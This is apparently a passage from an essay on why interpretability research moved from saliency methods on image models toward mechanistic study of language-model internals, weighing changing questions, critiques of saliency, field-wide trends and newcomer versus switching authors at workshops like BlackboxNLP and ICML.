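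Researchers at the first BlackboxNLP were already studying how networks work. They wanted to know what networks had learned about grammar, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. More people who studied whole networks came to ICML, and work on single decisions became a smaller part of its interpretability programmes. That work continues, for example in the 2025 paper on telling people how to get a different decision.

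A new question doesn't always need a new method. For example, McKenzie and colleagues used ordinary probes for one safety task, and Google DeepMind's researchers found that probes worked better than sparse autoencoders for another. The change in questions therefore explains the subjects of recent papers better than it explains why sparse autoencoders became popular.

The new methods may also have prompted the new questions. Someone who has just learned to train a sparse autoencoder may look for a problem it could solve and write the introduction afterwards. Someone coding the papers could check this by recording the question each paper addresses and comparing methods among papers with the same question. If papers about single model decisions had also shifted to studying model internals, the change in questions could not fully explain the change in methods.

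### Whether doubts about saliency came early enough

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah has said more than once that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. Saliency methods then dominated interpretability research on images, and doubts about them were growing.

The dates are consistent with the idea that criticism of saliency maps could have led researchers to study circuits. The main criticisms appeared in 2017 and 2018, and Olah's group published its first article on circuits in March 2020. The first clear workshop papers on circuits in language models came more than three years later. An effect on workshop papers can take that long to appear, especially when researchers publish on blogs in the meantime.

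Doubts about saliency methods could only have driven away researchers who used them. Language researchers had occasionally borrowed these methods from image research but relied mainly on probes, attention and neuron analysis. Newcomers from outside machine learning had no saliency research to give up. The doubts may have affected what these newcomers read and which methods looked promising to them, but that effect is weaker and harder to measure.

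The doubts also don't explain which methods researchers chose next. A researcher who lost faith in saliency maps in 2018 could have switched to TCAV or, from 2020, to concept bottleneck models, both of which work on images. Mechanistic researchers didn't reject gradients for good either, since attribution patching relies on them. The criticism probably mattered most to a small group around Olah, whose example influenced many others.

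### Whether all of machine learning moved to language models

Interpretability researchers may simply have followed the rest of machine learning in moving from images to language. In 2020, machine learning research still focused largely on images. Saphra found that over three times as many of that year's ICML papers cited CVPR, the main image conference, as cited any one of the ACL conferences on language. A few years later, hundreds of millions of people were using products that included language models.

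To test this explanation, a researcher would need to know what share of all ICML papers study language models. At least 35% of the titles at ICML's actionable workshop in 2025 name a language model, compared with none at WHI in 2017–2018. If a random sample showed that the share across the whole conference had also risen from 5% to 35%, interpretability would have followed the general trend, and its move to language models would need no separate explanation. If the conference's share had reached only 15%, interpretability researchers would have shifted to language models much more than other ICML researchers. Saphra's count is a starting point, but it covers only one year and so can't show a trend.

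Two pieces of evidence suggest that interpretability did move further. The vision workshop's organisers wrote in their funding request that most interpretability research was shifting to language models, leaving a gap in the study of vision models. They suggested that language processing has closer ties to safety, and that companies deal with safety concerns when they build large language models. The organisers had a reason to emphasise the gap, because they were making a case for their own event. Interpretability also grew faster than the other established tracks at ACL and EMNLP. A move from images to language cannot explain this, because nearly every paper there already concerned language.

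The general trend explains the new methods even less well. LIME and SHAP only need to query a model, so researchers could have kept using them on language models, and some did. Researchers at the vision workshop used sparse autoencoders on image models, so the method spread even where the type of model stayed the same. However, a chatbot's long answer contains no single decision to explain, which probably makes the older methods less convenient than they were for a classifier with two possible outputs.

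### Researchers who switched and researchers who arrived

A workshop's mix of methods can change because its regular authors take up new ones, or because new authors arrive with different interests. Suppose 100 researchers attend a group of workshops in 2018 and 10 of them study model internals. By 2025 all 100 are still attending and 25 now study internals. Another 100 have joined, of whom 65 do. (All these numbers are invented.)

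| | Researchers | Study internals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 2025, regular authors | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 2025, new authors | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| 2025, everyone | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The share has risen by 35 percentage points. Without the newcomers it would have risen by 15, so switching accounts for 15 points and arrivals for 20. To make this calculation with real papers, a researcher would look up each author's first workshop paper and its topic. BlackboxNLP would be the easiest place to start because its full papers are in one archive.

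Several well-known researchers clearly switched models or methods. Wattenberg helped develop TCAV for image classifiers in 2017 and by 2023 was studying the activations of a network trained on Othello. His Open Philanthropy grant with Viégas funds research on whether language models form an internal picture of the user and of themselves. Bau was studying the units of image networks in 2017, before he received grants for work on language models. Belinkov surveyed probes and similar methods in 2018 and was steering with sparse autoencoders in 2025. The careers of well-known researchers are the easiest to trace, so this list may make switching look more common than it was.

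Newcomers probably mattered more at ICML. The mechanistic workshop accepted almost four times as many papers in 2024 as the first WHI did, and Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute much of the recent growth in interpretability research to the mechanistic community, though they don't support this with a count of authors. BlackboxNLP barely grew between 2018 and 2025, so newcomers could have changed its mix of methods only by replacing earlier authors.
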